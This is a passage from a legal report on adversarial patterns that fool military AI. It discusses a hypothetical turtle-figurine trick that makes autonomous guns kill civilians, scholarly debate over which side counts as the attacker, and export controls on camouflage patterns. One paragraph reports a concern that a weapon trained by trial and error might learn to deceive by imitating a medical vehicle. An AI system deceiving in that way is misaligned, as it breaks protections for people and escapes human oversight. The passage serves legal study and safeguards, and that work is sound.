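The third case builds on a printed turtle that Athalye and colleagues designed so that a network would label it a rifle. In Kwik's fictional version, an army called Alpha occupies a town and guards it with autonomous guns. Its enemy, Beta, has a vendor hand out turtle figurines at the market. Alpha's guns classify the people carrying the figurines as armed and kill dozens. The public outcry forces Alpha to withdraw the guns, as Beta intended.

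This is a civilian false positive, so under Kwik's scheme Beta has attacked the villagers with Alpha's weapons. It has broken the ban on attacking civilians, and those responsible may have committed a war crime. The Oslo Manual would lead to the same result because Beta intended the deaths.

The two approaches give different results if Beta only wanted to keep the guns busy while its troops passed, and foresaw indiscriminate fire without intending it. Alpha would then still be the attacker under the Oslo commentary, but Beta would be the attacker under Kwik's approach, because it could foresee that civilians would carry figurines handed out at a market.

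In either version, Alpha must still monitor its guns, intervene when they endanger civilians and make them reasonably resistant to known tricks. Civilians in many places own guns, so a rifle is weak grounds for shooting somebody, and Alpha's firing rule would be questionable even without the turtles.

Beta's intent could be difficult to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from how precisely the pattern controlled the weapon, and recommends that armies keep records and examine their systems after each use. Only Alpha is likely to have the data that would show why the guns fired.

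### Boothby's response and the manual in preparation

William Boothby, a retired legal officer of Britain's Royal Air Force, calls it a "parry" when a defender turns violence away from its intended target without choosing a new one, and he does not treat that defender as an attacker. His test depends on whether the defender wants to use the weapon, while Kwik's depends more on what the defender can foresee.

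Boothby returned to the question in August 2026, after Kwik received funding for a larger project on defences against military AI. In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he sees a strong argument that someone who takes complete control of a missile and uses it to cause harm becomes the attacker. He thinks that merely deflecting the missile is probably not an attack. He leaves open the many cases in between and hopes Kwik's project will clarify them. He also asks who commits the crime if one side's automated defence causes the other side's automated weapon to hit civilians.

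Gary Corn, a former US Army lawyer, is more sceptical of shifting responsibility (Corn 2026, in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*). He doubts that corrupting an enemy's decisions amounts to controlling its weapons, and warns that if it did, the enemy might escape its own duty to take precautions. Kwik replies that the weapon's owner must still monitor it and keep it reliable. This only partly answers the objection, because the owner would no longer have to weigh civilian harm against military gain. A court could avoid the problem by treating both sides as attackers, since the Protocol's definition does not limit an act of violence to one attacker.

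Lawyers may get more guidance from the *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, which the Lieber Institute is preparing with partner institutions. Drafting began in January 2025 under Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts, and Kwik is on the drafting team. The project is expected to run into 2027, and *AI Manual Workshop* (2026), a report from the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore, lists publication for 2028. The manual is meant to explain existing law, so like the Oslo Manual it will not bind states.

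At the Singapore workshop, Velenczei raised a problem that Kwik's categories do not cover well. A weapon that learns by trial and error might learn to imitate a medical vehicle because doing so keeps it safe, even though nobody told it to. She proposed checking before use which signals a weapon can send and whether its training rewards deception, testing it for deceptive behaviour, and requiring human oversight wherever protected signals are involved.

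### Selling patterns abroad

Export rules can restrict a pattern that is lawful to wear. The EU requires a licence to export goods on its dual-use list, which covers items with both civilian and military uses. Blengino and colleagues concluded in their opinion for Cap_able that its knitwear is not on the list.

The list's wording supports that view, because it defines goods by technical properties and its main entry on radiation-absorbing materials concerns radar and near-infrared wavelengths. A jumper knitted from coloured yarn affects cameras through visible light and has no unusual absorbing properties. An exporter may still need a licence for unlisted goods after learning that a buyer in a country under an arms embargo will build them into military equipment. This could apply to vehicle film for army trucks, but is very unlikely to apply to a few jumpers for a shop.

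Patterns made for armies come under different rules. The EU's Common Military List, which member states use to control arms exports, includes coatings and treatments for "signature suppression" that are specially designed for military use. A signature is whatever allows a sensor to recognise an object, such as its heat or radar echo. A film with a pattern computed to hide a tank from drone cameras could fit that description, although the list's drafters probably had heat and radar in mind.

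### US munitions rules

Military goods on the United States Munitions List, published in the online federal regulations (eCFR), generally need a State Department licence for export. Category XIII covers concealment, and its entry for clothing includes specially treated dyes and fabrics designed to reduce detection by sensors at wavelengths above 900 nanometres. People see light up to about 700 nanometres, so a shirt with a pattern in ordinary ink is outside this entry.

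Clothing designed for infrared cameras comes closer to being subject to export controls. Some security cameras use infrared lamps at 940 nanometres at night, while thermal cameras record much longer wavelengths. Long and colleagues' heated T-shirt targets a thermal camera, but its effect comes from a heating pad, not treated fabric. An American exporter of a similar shirt would have reason to ask the State Department for a ruling.

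Another entry covers materials and coatings specially designed to change the "electro-optical" and other signatures of military equipment by controlling how it absorbs, reflects or emits radiation of any wavelength. Printed film works by reflecting light, and a camera is an electro-optical sensor, so film computed to hide an armoured vehicle from detectors could well be covered. The entry concerns reduced "detectability", which can include detection by software, though an exporter could object that the film makes the vehicle no harder for people to see. Film designed for civilian cars is less likely to be covered.

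Software and instructions can need an export licence even if no physical material crosses a border. Category XIII includes software for designing or optimising ways to manage the signatures of military equipment, and technical data for changing the "visual" signatures of military platforms. An American company that emailed a foreign customer a program for computing tank camouflage might therefore be exporting a controlled item. General patch code that researchers wrote for photographs of pedestrians was not made for military equipment, and the rules on technical data exclude information in the public domain. A pattern that a contractor computed on an army's own detector would have neither protection.
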